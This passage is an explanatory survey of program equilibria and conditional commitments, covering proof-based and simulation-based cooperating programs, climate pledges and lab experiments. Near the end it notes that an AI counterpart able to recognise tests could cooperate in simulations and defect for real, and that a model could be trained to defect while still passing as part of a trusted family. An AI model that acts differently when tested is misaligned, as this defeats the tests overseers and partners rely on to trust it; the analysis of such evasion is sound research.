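The players can hold a joint lottery without an outside referee. Each submits a proposed lottery over the outcomes, along with a number between 0 and 1 and a fall-back action. If the two proposals match, the mechanism adds the numbers, drops the whole-number part and uses the remainder as the draw. Suppose the agreed lottery has the agent fight if the draw is below 0.5. The numbers 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, so the draw is 0.3, and the agent fights and gets 10. The counterpart is bound to relinquish, although fighting would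 earn it 2 instead of 0. As long as one player picks its number at random, every draw is equally likely, whatever number the other picks. If the proposals differ, both play their fall-back actions, which in equilibrium they choose to hold each other to their minimax payoffs.

By the theorem, any two-player game with finitely many actions has a single set of such devices that can sustain every individually rational payoff pair the players could reach with a shared lottery. The devices are also voluntary, so a player can choose an ordinary action without committing, and no device can then respond to which action the player chose. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) proves a similar result for games in which players have private information.

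Commitments can even transmit such information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and digging it up takes two people. Each of two players lives at one of the places and knows whether the treasure is there, but they can't talk. Without commitments, they can meet at the treasure at most two times in three. With commitments, each player chooses between a "stubborn" device, which commits the player to staying home, and a "flexible" one, which sends the player to the other's home if the other chose the stubborn device, and to the third place if the other also chose the flexible one. If each player chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet at the treasure.

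### Forecasting the counterpart's text

These theorems establish which outcomes the players could sustain. There are usually many, so each player must guess which one the counterpart is aiming for. Suppose the agent submits a program under which both always cooperate, and the counterpart submits one under which the counterpart itself cooperates only half the time. Both players would prefer either outcome to mutual defection. But the programs' texts differ, so each program punishes the other, and both players get 0.

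Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale in an office with an unlimited stock of contracts. Buyer and seller may each sign any contract, and the sale goes through only if they sign the same one. They are unlikely to do so without talking first, but Kalai and colleagues think even a non-binding conversation makes it fairly likely. A conversation seems less likely to lead to agreement when the two sides want different contracts. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that the literature on program games has concentrated on equilibria and not studied how players might fail to coordinate on one.

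Players who want the same deal can still fail to reach it if they write their programs differently. Tennenholtz's article gives two versions of the identical-code program, one with "my-program" and "the-other-player-program" and the other with "P1" and "P2". The versions mean the same thing, but if each player submitted a different one, both programs would defect. An extra space in one program would have the same effect. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle and study programs that run the counterpart's program and respond to its behaviour.

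Suppose half of all counterparts submit some version of the identical-code program and the rest always defect. If everyone in the first half uses the same version, an agent that submits it expects 0.5 × 2 = 1. If ten versions are equally common, an agent that submits one of them expects only 0.1, so it misses nine tenths of the available cooperation. The program is still safe to submit, because it gets 0 against a defector or a different version, and always defecting would get 0 too. The identical-code program is therefore most useful when the players can agree on a file in advance, or when both can be expected to use the same published one.

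### Conditional commitments without source code

Governments, which have no source code to compare, can still make their commitments depend on each other by writing them in a standard format. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* that the Paris Agreement has been ineffective partly because most national pledges under it are unconditional, which lets large polluters free-ride. They propose that each country submit a *conditional commitment function*, which takes the other countries' actions as input and gives the least that the country will do in return. The function's output may never fall as the other countries do more, so a country cannot promise to do the opposite of what its counterpart does. The mechanism then finds the largest combination of actions that satisfies every country's conditions,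 and each country is bound to do at least its part.

Always picking the largest combination also settles the case of two players who promise to match each other, because it selects mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Heitzig and colleagues note that the resulting equilibria are program equilibria among a restricted class of programs. The outcome depends only on the actions a function prescribes, not on how it is worded.

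Their appendix contains a simple model that serves as a two-country example. If a country cuts its emissions by a share m and the other cuts by a share n, its payoff is

0.64 − 0.3m² + 0.18(m + n).

Left to itself, each country does best by cutting 30%, whatever the other does. Their joint payoff is highest if both cut 60%. For these two levels, the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Country B cuts 60% | Country B cuts 30% |
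|---|---|---|
| **Country A cuts 60%** | 0.748, 0.748 | 0.694, 0.775 |
| **Country A cuts 30%** | 0.775, 0.694 | 0.721, 0.721 |

Suppose each country offers to cut 60% if the other does, and 30% otherwise. The largest cuts that satisfy both offers are 60% each, so both countries get 0.748. B has no reason to withdraw its conditional offer. If it promised only 30% instead, A's condition would fail, both would cut 30%, and B would get 0.721.

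A still has to think about B's response when it sets its terms. If A offers to cut 60% in return for only 50%, B does best to cut exactly 50%, which gives B 0.763 and A 0.730. A would do better by insisting on 60% if B would agree to it. But if B will not go above 50%, insisting on 60% leaves both with 0.721. A can avoid this risk by offering to match whatever B cuts, up to 60%. B's payoff from cutting m is then 0.64 + 0.36m − 0.3m², which is highest at 60%. If domestic politics stops B at 50%, A also cuts 50% and each gets 0.745.

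Heitzig and colleagues suggest that each country could write its function into national law. In their example, country A passes a bill offering one gigatonne of cuts for every two gigatonnes cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D each offer 8 if the world total reaches 30. The offers add up to 34, so all four become binding without a treaty. If D stayed out, the total could reach only 26, so the conditions set by B and C would fail, A would have nothing to match, and no country would be bound.

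Heitzig and colleagues' theoretical case for the mechanism relies on *strong* Nash equilibria, which are stricter than ordinary ones because no group of players can gain by deviating together. In the games they consider, these equilibria always lead to efficient outcomes. Countries that could talk beforehand might well find one. Learning agents trained in the simple model did significantly better with the mechanism than without it, but did not reach a strong equilibrium. The simulations also assumed full compliance. A real country might repeal its law or fail to enforce it, and the others would then need monitoring and sanctions, as under an ordinary treaty.

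### Conditional offers in the laboratory

Experiments with people have tested a simpler rule of the same kind. In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Reischmann (2015) had 195 people play in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, each member received 10 points and either kept them or invested them in a shared project. Each investment gave 6 points to every member, so the investor lost 4 points and the other four members gained 24 in total. In some groups, members chose whether to invest. In the others, each member stated how many others would have to invest for them to invest too, and a computer selected the largest set of investors whose conditions were all met.

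Conditional offers raised investment. Over the last ten rounds, members of groups with conditional offers invested 93% of the time, compared with 60% in the other groups. In a second version, each member had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from the project and did not know who else was in that position. Members who did benefit invested 81% of the time in groups with conditional offers and 53% in the others. The first comparison covered only 15 groups and the second 24, but the differences are large and statistically significant.

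Nash equilibrium alone would not have predicted this success. The first version has an equilibrium in which everyone refuses, and others in which any two, three, four or five members invest. Reischmann attributes the success to members being able to make a better offer without risk. Suppose three members invest on condition that two others do, while the remaining two refuse. The investors get 18 points each and the refusers get 28 each. Either refuser can instead offer to invest only if all four others do, which changes nothing unless the other refuser makes the same offer. If both make it, everyone invests and gets 30 points.

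Of the 20 groups with conditional offers, 14 settled into a stable outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient, as this account predicts. But only about half of the individual offers fitted the account's definition of a safe improvement, so it describes the final outcomes better than the steps that led to them. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) is the later journal version of the theory and experiment. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the rule to contributions of different sizes. In its experiment, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when members knew each other's payoffs.

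The participants met the same partners in every round, so they could learn how others responded. An agent that commits only once cannot learn this way. Even with practice, cooperation in Reischmann's second version broke down towards the end. Some members tried to free-ride on a group that had already settled into cooperation. Once they withdrew, the others' conditions no longer held, so nobody invested.

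## Predicting the counterpart by proof or by simulation

The identical-code program compares two texts without predicting anything. A program that also cooperates with differently written counterparts has to predict what they will do, and this is circular. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they predict that the other will. The agent's program needs to determine what the counterpart's program predicts, which depends in turn on what the agent's program predicts. This chain has no end, so following it step by step never produces an action.

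A program can avoid the chain of predictions by looking for a mathematical proof of what the counterpart will do and giving up after a fixed amount of searching. It can also run the counterpart's program, if each run has some chance of ending without another prediction.

### Cooperating only on proof

The best-known proof-based program is *DupocBot*, short for "defect unless there is a proof of cooperation". It has a budget k, the maximum length in characters of the proofs it considers. DupocBot reads the counterpart's source code and checks every text within that budget to see whether it proves that the counterpart will cooperate with DupocBot. If one does, DupocBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The search always ends because there are only finitely many texts to check.

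The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a statement about numbers can also be a statement about what a program does.

The budget matters even against simple counterparts. CooperateBot always cooperates, but a formal proof that it cooperates with DupocBot takes some space. With a budget of 10 characters, DupocBot would find no proof and would defect, but a billion characters would be plenty.

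DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the counterpart cooperates. If the proof system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a defector and so never gets the −1 of a lone cooperator, whatever the counterpart or the budget. A designer can rely on this without any forecast, but needs one to estimate how often DupocBot will get more than 0.

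### Why two copies cooperate

Two copies of DupocBot with a large enough budget cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. It may seem that such a proof would have to show that the other copy finds a proof that the first copy finds a proof, and so on forever, in which case no proof would fit the budget and both would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what the copies would do, and about 95% guessed defection.

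The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Löb's theorem* states that if a proof system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true", it can also prove p. Critch and colleagues mention an illustration by the logician Raymond Smullyan, in which a cure works only if the patient believes in it. By Löb's theorem, a patient who knows this and reasons like a proof system will come to believe in the cure, so it will work.

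For two copies of DupocBot, let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate. So "if C has a proof, then C is true" follows from their source code, which is what Löb's theorem requires. Leaving aside the lengths of the proofs, the argument then runs as follows:

1. Take a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then C is true". A standard result in logic guarantees that such self-referring sentences exist.
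2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof of C.
3. If C has a proof, the copies find it and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, then C is true.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is equivalent to Ψ. Steps 2 and 3 therefore amount to a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, C is true, and both copies cooperate.

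The argument uses only the fact that each copy will find a short enough proof and act on it, so neither copy has to follow the other's reasoning level by level.

A real program can't search forever, so the proof of C has to fit within k characters. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length; a journal article followed in 2019. Roughly, if the system can prove for all large k that a proof of at most k characters would make a statement true, then the statement has such a proof once k is large enough. The proof gets longer as k grows because it has to mention k, but the number of digits in k grows much more slowly than k itself (one million has only seven digits), so the proof eventually fits within the limit.

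Two DupocBots with large budgets form a program equilibrium. Each gets 2, and a player who submits something else can't get 3, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Unlike the identical-code equilibrium, this one still holds if the code is worded differently, and Critch emphasises that such cooperation depends little on how the other program is implemented. Critch and colleagues add that DupocBot also cooperates with a broad class of other programs, roughly those that always cooperate with anyone whose cooperation is easy to verify. However, it defects against a program that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled to verify this.

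The result also holds without certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the counterpart cooperates with probability at least q. If q is 0.9 and their random draws are independent, two copies both cooperate at least 81% of the time.

### Friendlier programs can do worse

Unlike DupocBot, *CupodBot* cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof, within its budget, that the counterpart will defect. Two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot because it cooperates with an unreadable counterpart and never defects against a cooperator. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so Löb's theorem applies again, this time to defection.

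Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions from this. Suppose two companies get along mainly because neither knows much about the other, but each would defect if it became confident that the other was about to defect. Opening their books to each other could then start a self-fulfilling prophecy of defection. Companies that expect to reveal their inner workings should first adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will. They could then sign a joint statement that both will cooperate, and attach records of their inspections of each other. The statement would have no legal force, but each company's own policy would make it true. This is only an analogy, since no company's policies are as exact as a program, but it fits the way many agreements begin.

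Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved the conjecture for every budget, in a proof system they built for the purpose. In their system, one of the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" stands for 0 and the other for 1, but no axiom specifies which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

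CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions swapped everywhere, including in the statement it tries to prove. When the two meet with equal budgets, their searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. Each program was searching for a proof that the other would take its default action. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof within the budget.

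Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper, which describes a program that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the counterpart defects" and defects if it finds one. Critch and colleagues expected this program to cooperate with CooperateBot, but it defects against everyone once its search budget is large. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, a large enough budget therefore guarantees that the program finds a proof. Three specialists got this example wrong, which somewhat supports their own warning that designers may not foresee what such programs will do.

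The new results are less likely to contain slips of this kind, because Duclaux and colleagues had every step checked by Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Readers don't have to trust the models, but they do have to trust that ten basic definitions capture what the researchers meant.

### Proving that a search fails

Some pairings remain unsettled because one program has to prove that another program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that defects against CupodBot and cooperates with everyone else. It searches for a proof that its counterpart's code is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot it finds none, so it cooperates. DupocBot must prove that this search fails before it can cooperate in return, but a proof that no text of up to k characters identifies its code as CupodBot's may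 itself need more than k characters.

Whether such proofs fit depends on an open question in logic. A consistent system can always prove that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, since this is a finite check. Nobody knows whether it can do so in about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself. They settled 69, and the other nine depend on this question. They report their main results assuming that the proofs do not fit, then repeat the analysis assuming that they do.

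The same difficulty affects PrudentBot, a program designed to improve on DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the counterpart will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

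PrudentBot comes from work on programs with unlimited time to search for proofs, including *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) by Bárász, Christiano and colleagues. No real program has unlimited time, but Critch and colleagues recount that Bárász and colleagues found an algorithm that works out in finite time how such idealised programs would act, and that is fast enough to run tournaments among dozens of them. To show that a proof-searching counterpart would defect against DefectBot, PrudentBot must prove that the counterpart's search fails. Peano Arithmetic can't prove this without assuming its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a stronger system for its second test.

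A stronger system doesn't remove the problem when budgets are limited. Duclaux and colleagues show that a bounded PrudentBot exists, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with its own copy, depends on the open question of whether the proofs fit within the budgets. Both pairings end in mutual cooperation if the proofs fit and in mutual defection if they don't.

This affects how much PrudentBot is worth to an agent. In the earlier population, 20% of counterparts cooperate unconditionally, 20% cooperate conditionally and the rest defect. Always defecting earns 0.6 on average and ordinary conditional cooperation earns 0.8. PrudentBot earns 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 1 if the conditional cooperators cooperate with it. If they don't, it earns 0.6, the same as always defecting. The agent therefore needs to forecast how conditional cooperators treat a program that defects against unconditional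 cooperators. Some would certainly defect against it, such as a simple program that does to its counterpart whatever the counterpart does to CooperateBot.

### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues also asked which of eight programs would do well if players could choose among them, with the standard payoffs. Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, the eight include four that test the counterpart by running it against simpler programs. *TitForTatBot* copies what the counterpart does to CooperateBot. *OBot* cooperates only if the counterpart cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. *DBot* and *EBot* defect if the counterpart cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise mostly cooperate.

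The players may randomise over programs, so the game has infinitely many equilibria. Researchers can describe them all by a finite list of *extreme* equilibria, the corner points from which the others arise as mixtures. There are 21, in three groups:

| Outcome | Extreme equilibria | Programs each player uses | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
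| Partial cooperation | 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. To see why they need DupocBot at all, suppose the counterpart submits either CooperateBot or DupocBot. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot. If the counterpart submits CooperateBot with probability above two thirds, DefectBot averages more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

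To find out which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs that meet at random. A program's share of the population grows whenever it earns more than average. They started 1,000 populations from random mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived, because each earns 2 against any of the three.

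The result held up fairly well when the list of programs changed. Removing CupodBot made no difference. Adding two hostile programs, one that defects only against CupodBot and one that defects only against DupocBot, lowered the share of populations reaching full cooperation to 97.5%. The program hostile to DupocBot cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage while DupocBot is rare. Adding two more proof-searching programs as well brought the share back to 100%. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about proof lengths, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped.

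These simulations include no penalty for searching for proofs. Among cooperators, DupocBot gets the same payoff as CooperateBot, so even a small penalty would leave it with the lower payoff of the two. Its share of the population would then shrink, perhaps until DefectBot could spread. Critch and colleagues had suggested including such a penalty in population studies, and it could well change the outcome.

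### Running the counterpart's program

A simulating program runs the counterpart's program and responds to the result instead of looking for proofs. As Cooper and colleagues explain, Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 article *Robust Program Equilibrium* uses randomness to stop two such programs from running each other forever. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates at once. Otherwise it runs the counterpart's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the resulting action.

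When two copies meet, each run either ends at once, with probability ε, or starts another run. The chance that the chain exceeds n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 1/ε. If ε is 0.05, each player's chain averages 20 runs and exceeds 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the action of the run after it, so two copies always cooperate, even if they use different values of ε.

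To see whether a counterpart would rather defect, suppose it submits a program that cooperates with probability p. Assume that it can't tell a simulation from the real encounter, so p is the same in both. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the standard payoffs, the counterpart gains 3 when the other side cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself, so it expects

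3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

This payoff rises with p as long as 2 − 3ε is positive, which means ε is below 2/3. The counterpart then does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. If ε is 0.05, always defecting would earn it only 0.15. The earlier rule for when cooperation is worthwhile gives the same threshold, because the counterpart's cooperation raises the other side's chance of cooperating from ε to 1, and this increase must exceed 1/3.

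Against a defector, the simulating program cooperates by chance with probability ε and so loses ε on average. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. At ε = 0.01, the program needs 100 runs on average to cooperate with a copy.

### More players and fewer shared coins

If three players use Oesterheld's program and each simulates both of the others, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. This is more than one for any ε below one half, so the runs may multiply without end. Simulating only one player, chosen at random, sometimes helps, but not when a program has to know who defected first to punish the right player.

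Cooper and colleagues solved this by letting the simulating program control the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on the same sequence with some of the early numbers removed. The simulated programs therefore get lower counts, so the process must end. This gives the program a history of simulated moves, as though the players had met repeatedly, and it can respond to any part of that history.

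In one example, two players can each either give everyone 3, themselves included, or take 8 for themselves. A third player can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. A player who defects gains 5, but loses 3 if the third player punishes them and another 3 if the other player stops cooperating. Each of these responses occurs with probability at least 1 − ε, so the expected loss is at least 6(1 − ε), which is more than the gain of 5 when ε is below 1/6.

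If the programs all read the same random sequence, these equilibria can give the players any payoffs they could reach with a shared lottery, as long as each gets more than its minimax payoff. If each program has only its own random numbers, some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem can't be achieved. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates dividing 30 pieces of gold. Each gets 10 if all cooperate. If the first pirate runs off with more than his share, he gets 14, unless the other two *both* hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

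Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout each simulation. Each of the other two pirates' programs independently detects the defection with probability 3/4, so both hire lawyers only 9 times in 16. The first pirate averages 10.75, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. If the others respond by defecting instead, he still averages about 10.66.

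In general, a player can deviate with some probability, and the others can at best match that probability in their responses. Without shared randomness, they can't coordinate those responses. An outcome can be an equilibrium of these programs only if no such deviation benefits the player who makes it. This limitation disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. Cooper and colleagues also prove that no simulation-based program can recover all of Tennenholtz's outcomes without shared randomness.

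### When simulation costs something

So far, both programs could simulate each other for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) lets only one player simulate and makes that player pay for it. In its example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI system manage it. If the company cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If it cheats, it takes $150,000 and Alice loses her $100,000. Without simulation, the company would cheat with high probability if Alice trusted it, so she doesn't trust it and neither side gains anything.

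Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI system in a test environment and find out what it will do. In equilibrium, she can't always simulate, because the company would then always cooperate and she would be wasting her money. But if she never simulated, the company would cheat. In the cooperative equilibrium, she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the company, and the company cheats 7% of the time.

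At these odds, neither side can do better by changing its strategy. The company averages $25,000 whether it cooperates or cheats, since cheating earns it $150,000 one time in six. Alice averages $16,250 whether she simulates or trusts blindly. Either way, she gains $25,000 in 93% of cases. Simulating costs her $7,000 each time, while trusting blindly loses her $100,000 in the other 7% of cases.

If simulation becomes cheaper, the company cheats less often, 1% of the time when simulation costs $1,000. Alice still simulates five times in six, because her rate depends only on the company's payoffs. If simulation costs more than $20,000, Alice would spend more on it than the deal is worth to her. The option to simulate makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because even when simulation is cheap, there is an equilibrium in which she expects cheating and walks away without checking.

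Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation makes a better equilibrium for both sides possible whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, apart from some games with ties. Elsewhere it can do harm:

- In a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. If the players are trying to guess each other's number, a player whose choice the other can simulate will lose.
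- Simulation can hurt the simulator. In one game the simulator gets 2 and the counterpart 1. With free simulation, the counterpart can choose an action it would otherwise avoid, knowing that the simulator will see it and adapt. The simulator then gets 1 and the counterpart 2.
- Simulation can hurt both. Two people could start a business worth 100 to each, after which one of them protects her profits with a password. If her partner can simulate her choice of password, he can steal the money. She expects this and refuses to start the business.

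In all these games, the simulator plays its best response to what it learns. This rules out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best response to a cooperator is to defect. Oesterheld's program succeeds there because it is committed to copying the action it predicts. Cooperation in this game therefore requires a commitment to reward the counterpart's cooperation as well as a good prediction of it.

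### Proof and simulation compared

| | DupocBot | Oesterheld's program |
|---|---|---|
| **Main computing cost** | Searching texts of up to k characters | About 1/ε program runs against a copy |
| **Average loss to a defector** | 0 | ε |
| **Condition for cooperating reliably** | A proof that the counterpart cooperates fits the budget | The counterpart cooperates when simulated |
| **What the program must know** | Source code clear enough to reason about | A program it can run, with inputs of its choice |

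Searching for a proof by checking every text in alphabetical order is too slow to be practical, because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that Löb's argument doesn't depend on the order. If both programs tried the published proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. That works for counterparts similar to those the designer anticipated, but an unfamiliar design needs a new search. In 2022, Critch and colleagues left open whether a practical DupocBot could run on an ordinary computer, though they expected that it could. Duclaux and colleagues still consider the full search impractical, and worked out their programs' actions mathematically instead of running them.

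If one run of the counterpart costs a dollar and ε is 0.05, simulation in a cooperative encounter with a copy costs each side about $20. Cooper and colleagues' programs for several players finish with probability 1, but their expected running time can be infinite. Most of the runs are duplicates, so storing their results makes the expected time finite.

Both methods can handle changes in wording that would defeat the identical-code program. Simulation can handle more variation because it doesn't require understanding why a program acts as it does. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible, whereas running the network is easy. An agent that expects opaque counterparts would therefore gain little from DupocBot beyond safety.

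DupocBot and Oesterheld's program should also be able to cooperate with each other. If DupocBot cooperates, Oesterheld's program will too, either at once or by copying DupocBot's move. A proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would therefore make its own conclusion true, as Löb's theorem requires. However, Oesterheld's program would have to simulate DupocBot's whole proof search, which could be slow.

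Neither method helps if the counterpart runs different code from the code it shows. Kovařík and colleagues note that even an honest counterpart may refuse to share its code to protect trade secrets. Simulation also fails if the counterpart can recognise when it is being tested, which may become easier as AI systems grow more capable. Such a counterpart could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real encounter, leaving Oesterheld's program with a payoff of −1.

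## Committing with partial information about the counterpart

An agent often cannot read or run its counterpart's program. It may know only how the counterpart behaved in some tests, or that the two share a base model. Such a signal is usually consistent with several programs, some that would return the agent's cooperation and others that would exploit it. The agent needs a rule for responding to these signals, and it also has to forecast how the counterpart will respond to the signal that the agent's own program produces.

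### From signals to beliefs

Duclaux and colleagues extended the program game to cover this case. Both players choose from a finite list of programs, and each program takes as input a belief, which is a probability distribution over the programs on the list, instead of the counterpart's code. A *transparency map* τ determines this belief, so if the counterpart submits program π, the agent's program receives τ(π). Under full transparency, which DupocBot needs, τ(π) puts all the probability on π. At the opposite extreme, the map returns the same belief whatever the counterpart submits, so choosing a program is no different from choosing an action in the base game.

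A program designed for full transparency can act on a belief about its counterpart by taking a kind of vote. It works out what it would do against each program on the list, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 called the *caution parameter*. Suppose the belief is 60% DupocBot, 20% CooperateBot and 20% DefectBot. DupocBot would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.8. The voting version of DupocBot cooperates if α is 0.8 but defects if α is 0.9.

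The voting version loses DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation. Its proofs about the programs on the list are correct, but the counterpart may be one of the programs it would not have cooperated with. If the belief in the example is accurate, the program meets DefectBot one time in five and gets −1 when it does.

### Changes the counterpart cannot see

An agent's commitment can affect the counterpart only through the belief given to the counterpart's program as input. Suppose the agent can swap its program for another that acts differently but produces the same belief. The counterpart's program gets the same input either way, so it takes the same action. In the terms used earlier, q equals r, and an agent that keeps its commitment to cooperate gives up 1 without gaining anything in return.

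Duclaux and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive, and every action, there is another program that takes that action on receiving that belief and that the counterpart cannot tell apart from the original. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the base game, leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise.

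To see why, suppose that two programs form an equilibrium and both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent could instead submit a program that defects on the same belief and looks the same to the counterpart. The counterpart would still cooperate and the agent would get 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. The same argument works in any game. The agent can always switch undetected to a best response to the counterpart's action, so in equilibrium it must already be playing one. Conversely, base-game equilibria remain equilibria under every transparency map, for the same reason as under full transparency.

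If the counterpart knows only how the agent's program behaved on a set of test inputs, the agent can change what the program does on every other input without being noticed. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters opportunism only if the program cannot distinguish the real encounter from a test. Knowledge of a shared model family has a similar weakness. A developer who can train its copy of the model to defect while keeping it in the family can exploit any counterpart that cooperates because the model belongs to that family.

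The theorem's condition is strict, though. In a game with two actions, every program must have at least one lookalike, so on a list of eight programs the counterpart could receive at most four different beliefs. If even one program produces a belief of its own, the theorem no longer applies, and cooperation may be possible.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues looked for an answer in simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. They used voting versions of the same eight programs they had studied under full transparency. The belief about a counterpart gave more probability to programs that resembled the one it had actually submitted, and they measured resemblance in two ways:

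- *Behavioural* signals depend on how many of the eight programs two programs treat differently. DupocBot and TitForTatBot, for example, act differently only against OBot and CupodBot, so the distance between them is 2.
- *Syntactic* signals depend on how many edits turn the structure of one program's code into that of the other, relative to the size of the larger one.

In both cases the probability falls exponentially with distance. The researchers could make a signal more or less informative by changing how steeply it falls. They compared signals by their *transparency level* t, the average share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's program that a signal removes. Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one. A transparency level of 0.48 leaves 1.56 bits, about as much as for three equally likely programs.

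They then varied t in steps of 0.01 and worked out the equilibria at several levels of caution. These are the lowest levels of t at which they found a fully cooperative equilibrium:

| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 0.5, cooperation requires very little information. The behavioural threshold of 0.14 leaves as much uncertainty as there is among six equally likely programs, and the syntactic threshold of 0.07 leaves as much as among seven. At α = 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, and full cooperation appears at 0.48. At α = 1, cooperation requires certainty about the counterpart, and therefore full transparency. Syntactic signals are more useful up to α = 0.7, while behavioural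 signals are more useful at 0.8 and 0.9.

Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level. Even so, when the researchers simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Populations below it settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they kept cycling and both sides cooperated in about 20% of encounters.

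The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates for real systems. The list has only eight programs, and all the programs in a given run share the same α, so a designer can't use the results to decide how cautious to be towards counterparts with a different α. The results also depend on the unproved convention mentioned earlier, that proofs of another search's failure do not fit within the budget. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency. At the higher levels of caution, however, it also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears in between, so there is no single threshold.

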